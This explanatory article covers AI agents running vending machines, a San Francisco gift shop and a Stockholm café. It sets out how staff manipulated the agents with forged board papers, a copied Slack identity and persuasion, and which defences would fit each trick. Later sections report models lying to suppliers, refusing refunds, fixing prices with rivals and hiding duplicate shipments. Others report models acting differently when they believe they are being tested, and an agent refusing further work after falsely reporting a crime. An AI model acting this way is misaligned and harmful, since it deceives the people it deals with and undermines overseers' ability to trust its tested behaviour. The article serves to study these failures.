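After a week, Anthropic switched to the second version, with the newer Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash, the AI chief executive from its own shop. Cash ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius again rejected price cuts and special requests.

Long came back with a PDF purporting to show that the shop was a public-benefit corporation registered in Delaware, a type of company with a stated public purpose as well as a commercial one. Its supposed mission included "fun, joy and excitement" for the Journal's employees. She also forged the notes of a board meeting, naming people in the Slack channel as directors. According to the notes, the board had suspended all for-profit sales and Cash's power to approve decisions.

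At first, Claudius correctly told Cash that the notes appeared to be fabricated and that someone was probably trying to usurp Cash's authority. Cash replied that Long must get one of four named people to confirm the meeting, and that Claudius should not follow anything in the notes until then. But the two agents kept discussing the matter, and Cash eventually accepted the board's decision, after which everything was free again.

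Cash was right to ask for confirmation, but it asked the wrong people. The four it named seem to have been Journal staff, and "Rob" was presumably the Rob Barry who had invented the compliance rule. Anyone in the newsroom could get free snacks by saying yes. By demanding "actual board member verification", Cash also accepted that the board existed. Andon Labs had set up the business and could have told Cash at once that there was no such board.

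### An election with 164,000 votes

Anthropic's staff had already shown how easily Claudius would accept a false claim about who was in charge. When Claudius held a vote to name the new chief executive, one person suggested "Jimmy Apples" and convinced Claudius that Tim Cook, then the head of Apple, had confirmed that every Apple employee supported the name. Petersson told Latent Space that Claudius recorded 164,000 votes and called this revolutionary for democracy.

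An employee named Mihir suggested calling the chief executive "Big Dawg". According to Anthropic, a colleague claimed, without evidence, that their whole part of the company had voted for the name, and then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius confused naming the chief executive with choosing one, and announced that Mihir had won the job. Petersson remembers a more deliberate plot, in which Mihir persuaded Claudius that the vote was to choose the CEO and got friends to take part. He also says Mihir resigned the next day, whereas Anthropic says the project's overseers had to take back control.

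An agent at another of Andon Labs' machines created its own board of directors and appointed a trusted customer as chairman, whereas Long had to invent the board she used against Cash in the newsroom. Andon Labs does not mention any forged papers in the agent's case.

### $50,000 of credit for no money

The largest loss on paper came from a promotion that Andon Labs describes in its August 2025 safety report. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 launched a "Happy Hour" in which everything, including special orders, cost $1. One customer asked for a Tesla Cybertruck, an electric pickup truck, and the agent added it to the bill for $1.

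Another customer, whom the report calls Mark, saw nothing he wanted in stock and asked to buy credit for later. The agent offered him $50 of credit for $1. A customer called Ben then asked for 1,000 of these credits. The agent first took him to mean $1,000 of credit for $1,000, which would have done no harm. Ben told it to do the maths correctly, and it agreed to sell him $50,000 of credit for $1,000. Moments later, it let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying.

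| Step | Cash from Ben | Ben's credit |
|---|---|---|
| The agent issues 1,000 credits of $50 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Ben uses credit to pay the $1,000 bill | $0 | $49,000 |
| Ben uses credit to pay for $13 of Happy Hour orders | $0 | $48,987 |

Andon Labs counts this as a loss of $49,000. The two offers also made each other worse, because even a customer who paid $1 in cash for $50 of credit could spend it on 50 items at $1 each, getting each item for two cents. At $1 each, Ben's remaining credit would in theory have covered 48,987 Cybertrucks.

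A customer had earlier asked the agent to include a trust score and a business score in every message. The agent gave Ben ten out of ten for both throughout this exchange, and Andon Labs thought it prioritized the scores far more than profit. The customer's request had given the agent a second goal, which it could meet by being nice to people.

The shop never had to deliver the truck. After someone asked whether the promotion was financially viable, the agent sent Andon Labs an urgent message reporting costs of about $493,345 against revenue of $40. It eventually cancelled the Happy Hour orders. In the same message, the agent called Ben's $1,000 a "major cash injection" that was saving the shop from bankruptcy, though he had apparently paid it in the shop's own credit.

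### Copied names and invented promises

Two people on Slack can use the same display name, and Andon Labs' software originally passed only that name to its agents. Some customers noticed this, created a profile identical to an Andon Labs employee's, and convinced an agent to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. Nobody got a laptop, because a person still had to complete the purchase. The price should have made the agent suspicious, but even a very suspicious model would have struggled to distinguish the two accounts using the information it received.

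Other customers lied about earlier promises. Logan Graham told CBS News that a member of his team had tricked Claudius out of $200 by saying that it had already committed to a discount. *What Is Claude?*, an article by Lewis-Kraus in The New Yorker, reports that employees also made up discount codes, and one of them got 100% off. Such lies work well on an agent with a poor memory, since it can't rule out having made the promise.

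One customer pretended to have $1 million to spend on new language-processing algorithms. The agent, which worked for a snack business, wrote an email asking the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing some, but a human reviewer stopped the email.

### A guard on $10 an hour

Claudius came up with some of its worst ideas when nobody had lied to it. When an Anthropic employee reported seeing several people take items without paying, Claudius proposed messaging the thieves to demand the money, although it had no way to identify them. It then offered the employee $10 an hour to become its security officer. A colleague pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone and that the offer was well below California's minimum wage. Claudius backed down, adding that the job would have needed the CEO's approval anyway.

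The onion contract and the gold bars are similar to this case. Claudius and Cash were both ready to sign the contract until someone mentioned the Onion Futures Act of 1958, which bans onion futures. Anthropic's staff tried to buy gold bars for less than the market price. The minimum wage, the ban on onion futures and the price of gold are all easy to look up.

### Which defence fits which trick

The cases fall roughly into four types, though some mix two of them. Barry's invented rule, for example, was a case of forged authority, but Long had already used persuasion to make a giveaway seem normal.

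| Type | Examples | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | The Soviet vending machine; Happy Hour credits | Price floors that the agent can't change |
| Forged authority | The compliance rule; the board papers; the CEO election | Confirmation from someone outside the customer group |
| False identity | The copied Slack profile | Checks on the account and not only the name |
| Ignorance of law or price | The $10 wage; the onion contract; gold bars | A required search before any new kind of deal |

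The checkout software has to enforce the price floor. If the floor is only in the system prompt, a customer can talk the agent out of it, and Andon Labs saw agents give discounts after explicit instructions not to. A rule against selling any item below cost wouldn't have stopped Ben from buying credit at a fiftieth of its value, or from paying for that credit with the credit itself. The shop also needed to sell credit at face value and issue it only after receiving the money.

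Confirmation works if the owner decides in advance who can change the rules and gives the agent a way to reach those people that customers can't use. To guard against invented promises, the agent needs only a written record of every offer, which the customer database in Anthropic's second phase could provide.

An agent that ignores every customer who cites a rule can miss accurate warnings. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which classifies the ways AI agents sway one another, counts an appeal to higher-level rules as a persuasion tactic but excludes citing rules accurately. The employee who mentioned the Onion Futures Act was right and saved the shop from an illegal contract, while Barry's rule was fake. Both customers made unrequested claims about what the shop was allowed to do, so the agent had to check them to know which to obey.

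The same scheme describes a tactic called commitment, in which someone gets agreement to something small and harmless, then presents the real request as a similar step. The move from "Big Dawg" to "Big Mihir" to a human chief executive fits this tactic well. A limit on each step won't catch it, so the agent has to compare the latest request with its original instructions.

### Why the agents gave in

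Anthropic suspects that training for helpfulness made the models act like "a friend who just wants to be nice." This explanation fits Happy Hour very well. It fits the board papers less well, because Claudius at first called them a fraud and Cash ordered Claudius to ignore them. It also doesn't fully explain the $1 Cybertruck, which Andon Labs blames partly on a serious lack of general reasoning.

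Anthropic and Andon Labs told the Journal that Claudius may have broken down because its context window filled up and it lost track of its goals. The timing supports this, since both versions started strict and became less so later. But the attackers also had more time to learn what worked, which would produce the same pattern. Showing the forged papers to a fresh copy of the agent, with no chat history, would help separate the two explanations, but neither company has reported doing this.

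Graham also said that the model behind Claudius had fewer guardrails than the models Anthropic offers the public. Anthropic confirms that it added no sophisticated filters against attempts to manipulate the model. It's unclear how much such filters would have helped, because they mostly look for dangerous content, and a request for free crisps isn't dangerous in that sense, even with forged minutes attached.

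Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) offers a different explanation. People judge a request partly by who is making it and what is appropriate for their role, and they have an "interruption reflex" that makes them stop and reconsider when something feels off. Claudius had something like this reflex, since it stopped when it saw the board papers, but it had no way to make the pause last. A human shop assistant with the same suspicion would probably phone the owner and refuse to discuss it further until the owner answered.

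These explanations all concern the model, but the owners' decisions mattered at least as much. Claudius could set every price to zero because nobody had prevented it.

### A disaster or a useful test?

Stern saw the trial as "a complete disaster", and as a business it clearly was. The AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI systems, lists the Journal and Andon Labs as the parties harmed. Graham called the journalists the "most eloquent red teamers that I've ever seen" and treated each failure as something to fix. He expected Claudius or a similar model to make its owner a lot of money one day.

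Graham's reading of the cost is reasonable. For about $1,000 and some embarrassment, Anthropic learnt that a second agent doesn't protect the first from a forged document. A company that discovered this with its real accounts would lose much more. Graham also said that earlier models would have done far worse, but the trial offers little support for that, since Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5 both ended up giving everything away. The comparison slightly disadvantages Sonnet 4.5, which faced attackers with more practice.

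Loss-making weeks largely disappeared at Anthropic's own shops during the second phase, but a similar set-up collapsed at The Wall Street Journal. Anthropic's staff had grown tired of pressing for deals, while the journalists had just started. An AI manager's financial results may therefore depend as much on its customers' behaviour as on the model.

### Hostile testers and ordinary customers

The testers were unusual customers. Stealing from Claudius was their assignment, or at least a shared joke, and nobody risked a job or a fraud charge. Andon Labs says that people tried to trick each of its machines several times on most days, and admits that this may have made the tests less realistic. So the trials can't show how often an ordinary shop would lose money to such tricks.

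The experiments show that the weaknesses exist and that even rare attacks can do damage. Only two of the nearly 70 journalists, Long and Barry, talked Claudius into its giveaways, and everyone else then got free snacks. If one customer in a thousand were as determined as they were, a shop with 100 customers a day would have about a 10% chance of meeting at least one on any given day (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) and about a 95% chance over 30 days. Because a single success can change the price for everybody, limiting what one conversation can alter would help more than making the model slightly harder to persuade.

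Ordinary customers also have a stronger motive than journalists to trick an AI manager once the goods are worth stealing, and online they can try repeatedly under different names. But in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the main complaints about Andon Labs' public shop were a lack of customers and fast losses, not fraud. This is only weak reassurance, because a shop with few customers will also have few people trying to cheat it.

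### Do newer models resist better?

Models in 2026 seem harder to fool, but no one has repeated the newsroom trial under the same conditions. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes the closest attempt. About 25 Fortune editors and reporters asked an Andon Labs agent called Vendo to obtain supplies for a conference and immediately tried to break it. Vendo refused to buy firearms, marijuana and edible insects. One editor used Claude to forge a letter on hotel letterhead that named senior Fortune staff and presented a request as officially approved, but Vendo rejected that too.

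This is a better result than Cash's, but the test was probably easier. Petersson's comments suggest that the letter was an attempt to get illegal goods, which even the first Claudius refused to sell. Requests for free snacks are a harder test because giving snacks away harms only the owner. Vendo also made more ordinary mistakes, losing track of several orders, recording purchases it hadn't made, and rushing to order everything the night before the conference.

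*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) describes a larger test in which an AI did better on a narrower task. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and try to make it leak a secret. Nobody succeeded in 6,000 attempts. The assistant had a short list of things it must never do in response to an email, such as revealing passwords. An AI shopkeeper can't follow such a simple rule, because its job is to read customers' requests and act on the good ones.

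The results also vary a lot between models. Manic (2026) describes 6,156 shopping trips by nine models in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*. The models bought an obviously fake deal 37% of the time overall, but Claude Opus never did. CBS News (2026) warns in *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* that AI systems were still steering real shoppers to websites that scammers had built. This is the same kind of deception as the copied Slack profile, except that the AI is acting for the buyer.

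Andon Labs has added dishonest suppliers to its simulated vending business, based on lessons from the real machines, according to Futurism. A simulation can put every model through similar scams, so it should give a fairer comparison than a newsroom trial. Models that are harder to cheat may also be more willing to cheat others. In August 2026, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* reported that some of the newest models in the simulation had coordinated prices with their competitors, and that one of them soon undercut the minimum price it had proposed.

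## What do AI managers do when told only to maximise money?

Some of the strongest AI managers lie when money is their only goal. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated vending machine with orders to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. It earned a record amount, but it also made up quotes to push suppliers' prices down and failed to pay a customer's refund. A year earlier, Claudius had nearly the opposite fault in Anthropic's office, where it gave up profit to please people.

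Greater ability doesn't fully explain the change. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score in September 2026 and never lied, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

These results come from simulated companies, where researchers can set the goal exactly and repeat the same year several times, but nobody loses real money.

### GPT-4o and the virtual board

Researchers at Cambridge Judge Business School tested this in 2024 with a game about running a car company. The players were 344 students from Asian universities and managers from a South Asian bank, according to heise online's *AI as boss*. The game modelled the US car market, including shocks such as Covid-19, and players made strategic decisions for each financial year. Each round had more than 500,000 possible combinations of decisions, according to The Lowdown (2024).

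Players had to raise the company's market value and avoid being fired by a virtual board, which set its own performance targets. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, played after the people had finished. The researchers compared it with only the two best students and two executives.

Mwanaspoti's *Can generative AI replace your CEO?* quotes the researchers, Mudassir, Munir, Ansari and Zahra, saying that GPT-4o beat the top human players on nearly every measure. It designed appealing cars, kept costs low and overtook the best student on market share and profitability. But the board dismissed it sooner than it dismissed the students, because it coped badly with a sudden, pandemic-like market collapse. It had pursued growth and short-term profit, which presumably left the company with little in reserve. The two executives made the same mistake, and the board dismissed them early too.

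Four people are too few to show how AI compares with human chief executives, and Entrepreneur notes that the researchers' own education start-up designed the game. The study also tested only a few large decisions. Andon Labs had GPT-4o run a simulated vending machine, which involves thousands of small decisions, and the model finished with less money than it started with.

### How Vending-Bench works

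Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, gave each agent $500 and an empty machine with 12 slots, and charged it $2 a day. The agent then had to do what a small trader does:

1. It searches the web for popular products and nearby wholesalers, and emails the wholesalers.
2. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies, using real information about what each company sells.
3. The agent orders by email, giving the quantities, a delivery address and an account to charge. The goods arrive a few days later.
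4. A second agent, standing in for a human worker, fills the machine, sets prices and collects the cash on the first agent's instructions.
5. Once a day, the program calculates how much customers buy.

For each product, GPT-4o picks a reference price, a base level of sales and a price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales react to price. In simplified form:

sales = base sales × (1 + elasticity × (price − reference price) / reference price)

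The program then adjusts the result for the weekday, month, weather and variety of products, and adds random noise. Suppose cans cost $1 wholesale and ten sell each day at a reference price of $2, with an elasticity of −1.5. Raising the price by 20%, to $2.40, cuts sales by 30%, to seven, and daily profit falls from $10 to $9.80. The agent doesn't see the elasticity, so it has to work out good prices from its sales.

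A run lasts up to 2,000 messages but ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The agent can read only the most recent 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of its history, but it can keep notes. Its score is its net worth, meaning its cash (including any still in the machine) plus unsold stock at wholesale prices. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times, and one person with no experience of the task played once, for five hours.

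| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Average day on which sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| One person | $844 | $844 | 67 (end of the run) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average score was more than twice the person's, but it made money in only three of its five runs and sold nothing in the worst one. That variation would matter to a business owner, because a real shop gets only one run.

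### How the long runs broke down

Most breakdowns began with a small mistake. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and the agent told the worker to fill the machine that morning, before the goods had arrived. The worker reported an error. A person would have checked again in the afternoon, but the agents often decided that something had gone badly wrong.

In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, but the $2 fee kept leaving its account. It reported this to the FBI as a cybercrime and refused to do any more work. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly accused a supplier of keeping its $272.50 without sending the goods. It threatened legal action with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second, and eventually demanded more than $30,000. In its worst run, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages describing actions instead of using the tools to carry them out.

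Some agents recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up and started writing a story about its own despair. While writing, it noticed from the date of an email that its goods had arrived only after it tried to stock them, and it went back to selling.

Backlund and Petersson doubted that a full context window caused these failures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days after its context window filled, and across nine models the correlation between the date the window filled and the date sales stopped was only 0.17. GPT-4o mini also did worse with a larger context window than with a smaller one. These results count somewhat against the theory that Claudius gave in to the Wall Street Journal's reporters because its context window had filled, although Claudius ran on later models in a very different setting.

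Dishonesty wasn't the main problem in 2025. Haiku's threats were absurd, but it seems to have believed that the supplier had cheated it.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the $3.50 refund

Andon Labs later replaced the test with a harder one, described in *Vending-Bench 2*. Suppliers may now overcharge, send something other than what they offered or go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand refunds. Each run lasts a simulated year. Unsold stock no longer counts, so the score is the final bank balance. Andon Labs also built a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, in which several agents run machines at the same location and can email and trade with one another. Other researchers have since built a simulated company in *CEO-Bench* (2026).

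Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $8,017.59, above Gemini 3's previous record of $5,478.16. GPT-5.2 made $3,591, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*.

Opus 4.6 treated people much worse than Claudius had. It did not pay a customer's $3.50 refund and listed "Refund Avoidance" among its strategies. Inc. reported that it quoted made-up supplier prices in negotiations. In the Arena it agreed prices with competitors and, according to Futurism, sold stock at a markup to rivals that badly needed it.

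The refund was worth about 0.04% of the final balance, so avoiding refunds can't have made much difference unless the agent did it very often. Lower supplier prices matter more, because they increase the profit on every can. But Andon Labs credits its top models with working steadily all year and negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers, none of which requires lying. Nobody has published an estimate of what Opus 4.6 would have earned if it had negotiated honestly.

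### The models that followed

Honesty rose and fell across later Claude models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no lies by Opus 4.8, though the model still sometimes fixed prices with rivals. Deceptive negotiation returned in June with Fable 5, which Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes as finding ways to justify its conduct to itself. Opus 5 set a record in July but invented supplier bids and paid only $8.54 in refunds over six Arena games, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

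By late September the main results were as follows.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented supplier bids; joined price agreements in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; refused most refunds |
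| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers; refused refunds; rejected price agreements |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Lied to suppliers; avoided refunds |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices |

Each model had only five or six runs, so small gaps in this table may be due to chance. Even the best model fell far short of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs has estimated a good strategy could earn in the year. The balances leave out the cost of running the models, which was $810 a run for GPT-6 Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol.

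Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or the model's reasoning shows that it invented the number deliberately. In one clear case, Opus 5.5 took the prices it had agreed with one supplier, multiplied them by about 0.79, and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the reduced amounts for months. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a can of soda, and its supplier had refused its request for $1.00. It then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the false price.

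A human buyer might bluff like this too, but Grok 4.7 also wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments from the suppliers that had sent them. An agent that rereads such a note may repeat the practice for months.

### Does greater ability make a model dishonest?

Deception takes some skill. To profit from a false quote, an agent has to know the real price, choose a lower one that a supplier will believe, and stay consistent afterwards. A model that can't tell whether its drinks have arrived would struggle to do this, which may partly explain why the earliest agents showed so little deception.

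But ability doesn't make a model deceive. GPT-6 Astra earned 68% more than Opus 5.5 without lying, while GPT-6 Sol, which came from the same developer as Astra and had a similar score, did lie. Differences in how companies train each model probably matter a great deal, though the scores can't show which part of the training is responsible.

Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 and earned much less, but mostly for reasons other than its honesty. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run, and it often left its machine mostly empty. Honesty may have made it pay more in negotiations, where Opus 4.7 got prices about half as high. But Opus 4.8 did much better when Andon Labs reduced its reasoning, which suggests that honesty wasn't the main problem.

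### "Do whatever it takes"

The two instructions differed in tone. Claudius's prompt, as Anthropic published it, told it to generate profits by stocking popular products. Opus 4.6 was told to "do whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance, as quoted by Radio Royal and other outlets. The Vending-Bench 2 prompt also states that only the agent's final balance will count.

An employee given this instruction would probably assume that fraud was still forbidden, but taken literally, it permits anything that raises the balance. The simulation may also reward acting on it literally. Sales depend on factors such as price, season and weather, and Andon Labs doesn't list a shop's reputation among them. If reputation doesn't affect sales, each refund is a pure loss, and because the run ends after a year, the agent has no reason to protect the business after that. A real shop that treated customers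 this way could expect bad reviews.

The blunt wording may make cheating more common, but it can't explain why some models cheat and others don't on the same task. The wording alone also can't explain the contrast between Claudius and Opus 4.6, because both the model and the instruction changed. A fair test would be to run each model with each prompt, then repeat the runs with an added rule against lying to suppliers. Andon Labs doesn't seem to have published such a comparison.

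### Simulated customers

Vending-Bench 2 mostly simulates customers with a formula. They can write to complain, but they don't spend 140 messages persuading the agent that it is a Soviet vending machine, as one person did with a real vending agent. Backlund and Petersson told Latent Space that real people behave in ways that agents don't meet in simulations.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the best models in the simulation in late 2025, at about the time it was giving away the Wall Street Journal's snacks. An agent can therefore look commercially sensible simply because nobody is asking it for favours.

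The lack of real people is a weaker explanation for the lying. Sonnet 4.5 also dealt only with simulated suppliers and rivals, yet it turned down a price agreement on the grounds that integrity mattered more than short-term gains. Opus 4.8, by contrast, seemed to refuse misconduct mainly to avoid a penalty.

In the Arena, that fear had little basis. According to Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, agents could report one another to a "management" address, but they only ever got a reply saying that management had received the report and might or might not act, and management never intervened.

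High simulated profits also don't guarantee real ones. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has agents start real businesses, and its early listings show few sales and mostly losses. One agent's service for printing funeral programmes made two sales and lost $503.

### Models that recognise the test

An agent that knows its suppliers aren't real may see a false quote as a move in a game. Opus 4.8 was often aware that it was in a simulation, and before joining one price agreement it reasoned that the simulation allowed it. Another time, it turned down a similar deal because it was "probably against the rules". Awareness of the simulation can therefore lead a model to accept or refuse such deals, depending on what it thinks the test is measuring.

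*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment outside the vending simulation that supports this. The experiment gave Claude models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but barely changed that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which fell from 57% to 53%. This is tentative evidence from one task, but it suggests that newer models may look more honest when they think someone is checking their honesty.

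Anthropic's own tests leave a similar gap. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity showed a link between awareness of being tested and a choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company said little about whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse.

Recognising the vending simulation as a test seems to have cost Fable 5.2 money. It recalled the Vending-Bench paper, including the reference prices and elasticities behind the demand formula, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. This was partly correct, since Andon Labs does build dishonest suppliers and refund demands into the test. But Fable 5.2 was so cautious that it placed only small orders, which didn't qualify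 for wholesale prices, and it finished twelfth.

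## Could an AI manager run a real shop or café at a profit?

Probably no AI manager had run a real shop or café at a profit by the end of 2026. Andon Labs opened a gift shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm in April of that year, each with an AI agent in charge. Both were still losing money in September, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), which summarises a post by Andon Labs.

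In the same post, Andon Labs said the best models had been able to run a vending machine at a profit since late 2025. A machine in someone else's office needs no shop lease or full-time staff, but the company named rent and wages as the main difficulties for its two new businesses.

### A gift shop in Cow Hollow

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease in Cow Hollow at $7,500 a month ($270,000 in total). According to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, it gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 and told the agent to do whatever it wanted. Luna chose the concept, stock, prices and opening hours. It also had authority over supplier contracts, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* reports that Luna used Yelp to find painters for the store.

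Andon Market's website describes the shop as a "lifestyle boutique" with art prints, books, games, candles, stationery and artisan food, open 56 hours a week. Bloomberg noted the word game Bananagrams, several books about AI and the surplus of candles. Luna's logo also varied between uses, perhaps because Luna had a new version drawn each time instead of reusing one file.

Less than two weeks after opening, Luna predicted a profit within three months. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna's owners thought this unlikely, and also mentions large, unnecessary orders. The store did not meet that prediction. Sources put Luna's spending at about $13,000 in April, and by September the $100,000 was down to $60,000, according to an SFGate article that Slashdot quotes.

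The shop's most obvious problem was a lack of customers. iter.ca's *I went to the AI-run store in SF* describes a visit in April when there were few, and SFGate's reporter found the shop empty on a sunny weekday afternoon five months later. When IEEE Spectrum interviewed a clerk about an hour into a shift, two people had come in, and both had left with free pins and stickers without buying anything.

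SFGate also reported that running Luna's AI model cost far more than the shop took in. If so, the shop would have lost money even without paying for rent, staff or stock, although an AI manager is supposed to save the wages of a human one.

Part of that cost was avoidable. The clerk wasn't allowed to sell SFGate's reporter a can of Olipop soda. The reporter had to pick up a telephone and tell Luna what he wanted, and Luna replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops. Andon Labs was paying for both a clerk and an AI system to handle a sale that the clerk could have completed faster alone, though the arrangement makes sense as a way to study Luna.

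### What the shop would need to sell

We can roughly estimate how far the shop was from a profit by assuming that its two full-time workers earn $20 an hour and that half of each sale is left after paying for the goods. Neither assumption is unusual for a gift shop.

| Monthly item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Rent | $7,500 |
| Two full-time workers | about $6,900 |
| Rent and wages together | about $14,400 |
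| Sales needed to cover them | about $28,900 |
| Sales needed per opening hour | about $119 |

The shop would need six $20 purchases every hour it was open, not counting the cost of the AI model. Luna could improve the figures with better stock or higher margins, but pricing can't make up for hours without sales.

The shop probably lost more than the $40,000 missing from Luna's balance. On the same figures, five months of rent and wages would come to about $72,000, and sales were too small to cover much of the difference. Andon Labs, which formally employs the workers, probably paid some of these bills from other funds.

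None of this proves that a person would have made the shop profitable. Nobody ran a similar shop nearby for comparison, and many gift shops run by people fail. Some of Luna's decisions were also sensible. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, mentions art that the shop takes on consignment, paying the artist only after a sale. Unlike the candles, an unsold print takes up wall space but little of the shop's money.

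### A café that boomed and failed in the same week

The café opened in Stockholm's Vasastan district on 18 April, according to Business Today (2026). Its manager was Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini model, which had a budget of just over $21,000. Andon Labs told Mona to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details itself.

Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported that by early May the café had taken in more than $5,700 and had less than $5,000 of its budget left. On 12 May Landymore (2026) wrote in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona was driving the café out of business. On 15 May PYMNTS published *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), which covered the first two weeks of trading.

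Both headlines have some basis. The café found customers and took in thousands of dollars in its first weeks, and PYMNTS presumably had those sales in mind. Landymore looked at the budget, more than three-quarters of which had been spent. Neither figure is enough to tell whether the café was making or losing money on an ordinary day.

That depends on how much of the spending was for setting up. A café buys its cups and furniture once, but it pays for milk and wages every week. Here are two ways the $16,000 could have been split, using invented figures.

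| | Mostly set-up | Mostly running costs |
|---|---|---|
| One-off set-up costs | $12,000 | $4,000 |
| Running costs so far | $4,000 | $12,000 |
| Sales so far | $5,700 | $5,700 |
| Running result | $1,700 profit | $6,300 loss |

The bank balance would look the same in both cases, but in the first the café could stay open as long as customers kept coming, and in the second it would run out of money within weeks.

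UNB's *AI agent runs experimental Stockholm café as experts raise concerns* reports that much of the money was spent on set-up. Landymore blamed needless supplies, which is harder to believe, since even Mona's 3,000 rubber gloves, for example, would have cost only $240 at $8 per box of 100.

Even so, the café was probably running at a loss. Sales of $5,700 in about three weeks come to roughly $270 a day. If ingredients took a third of that, the remaining $180 would pay one barista for nine hours at $20 an hour, with nothing left for rent. Some of the early customers also came out of curiosity and may not return. One student told Euronews that she wanted to see what a café with an AI manager was like.

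By September the café had been open for five months, and set-up costs were no longer a good explanation for its losses.

### Gloves, eggs and tomatoes

Besides the gloves, Mona bought 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits for a café with a handful of staff. It also ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. When the baristas pointed this out, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. For fresh sandwiches, it bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes, according to the Andon Labs post that Willison (2026) quotes in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. The baristas put the oddest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them and called it the "Hall of Shame".

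Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed Mona's limited context window. Once an old order drops out of it, Petersson said, Mona "completely forgets" having placed it. This would explain the 3,000 gloves if Mona bought them in several orders, each of which may have been sensible without a record of the others, but not if it bought them all at once.

A stock list would prevent most repeat orders, because the agent could look up how many gloves the café had without remembering when it bought them. Claudius had such a list in the second phase of Project Vend.

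Mona made the mistake with the eggs because it didn't know the kitchen had no stove, and remembering every order perfectly would not have changed that. A human manager learns this by walking in, but Mona knew only what somebody had told it or what it had thought to ask. The remedy is a written inventory of the equipment and a rule to check it before adding anything to the menu.

The canned tomatoes are a stranger case. Mona had noticed that fresh tomatoes were spoiling too fast, and canned ones do solve that problem, but they make a sandwich wet. Gemini's training data surely includes enough recipes to show this, so Mona probably had the knowledge and failed to use it. Mona could also have easily asked a barista first.

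Luna had similar trouble in San Francisco. It mistook a built-in electrical cover in photographs of the shop floor for a loose coaster and repeatedly asked a clerk to remove it. The repeated requests suggest that Luna also failed to retain the correction.

The way Andon Labs divides the work might add to these problems. Fortune describes a lead agent with sub-agents for buying, logistics and messages to customers. If a barista tells one agent about the missing stove, the agent that buys the eggs may never receive that information.

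Mistakes in ordering bread probably hurt the café more than unused items on the shelf, such as napkins, which keep for years. On some days Mona ordered too much bread. On others it missed the bakery's deadline, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu and the café lost that day's lunch sales.

### What the agents did well

Mona arranged the café's electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and applied for the food permits. It also designed the menu, set the prices, found the coffee beans and opened accounts with bread and pastry wholesalers. It finished this work in time for the café to sell coffee in April.

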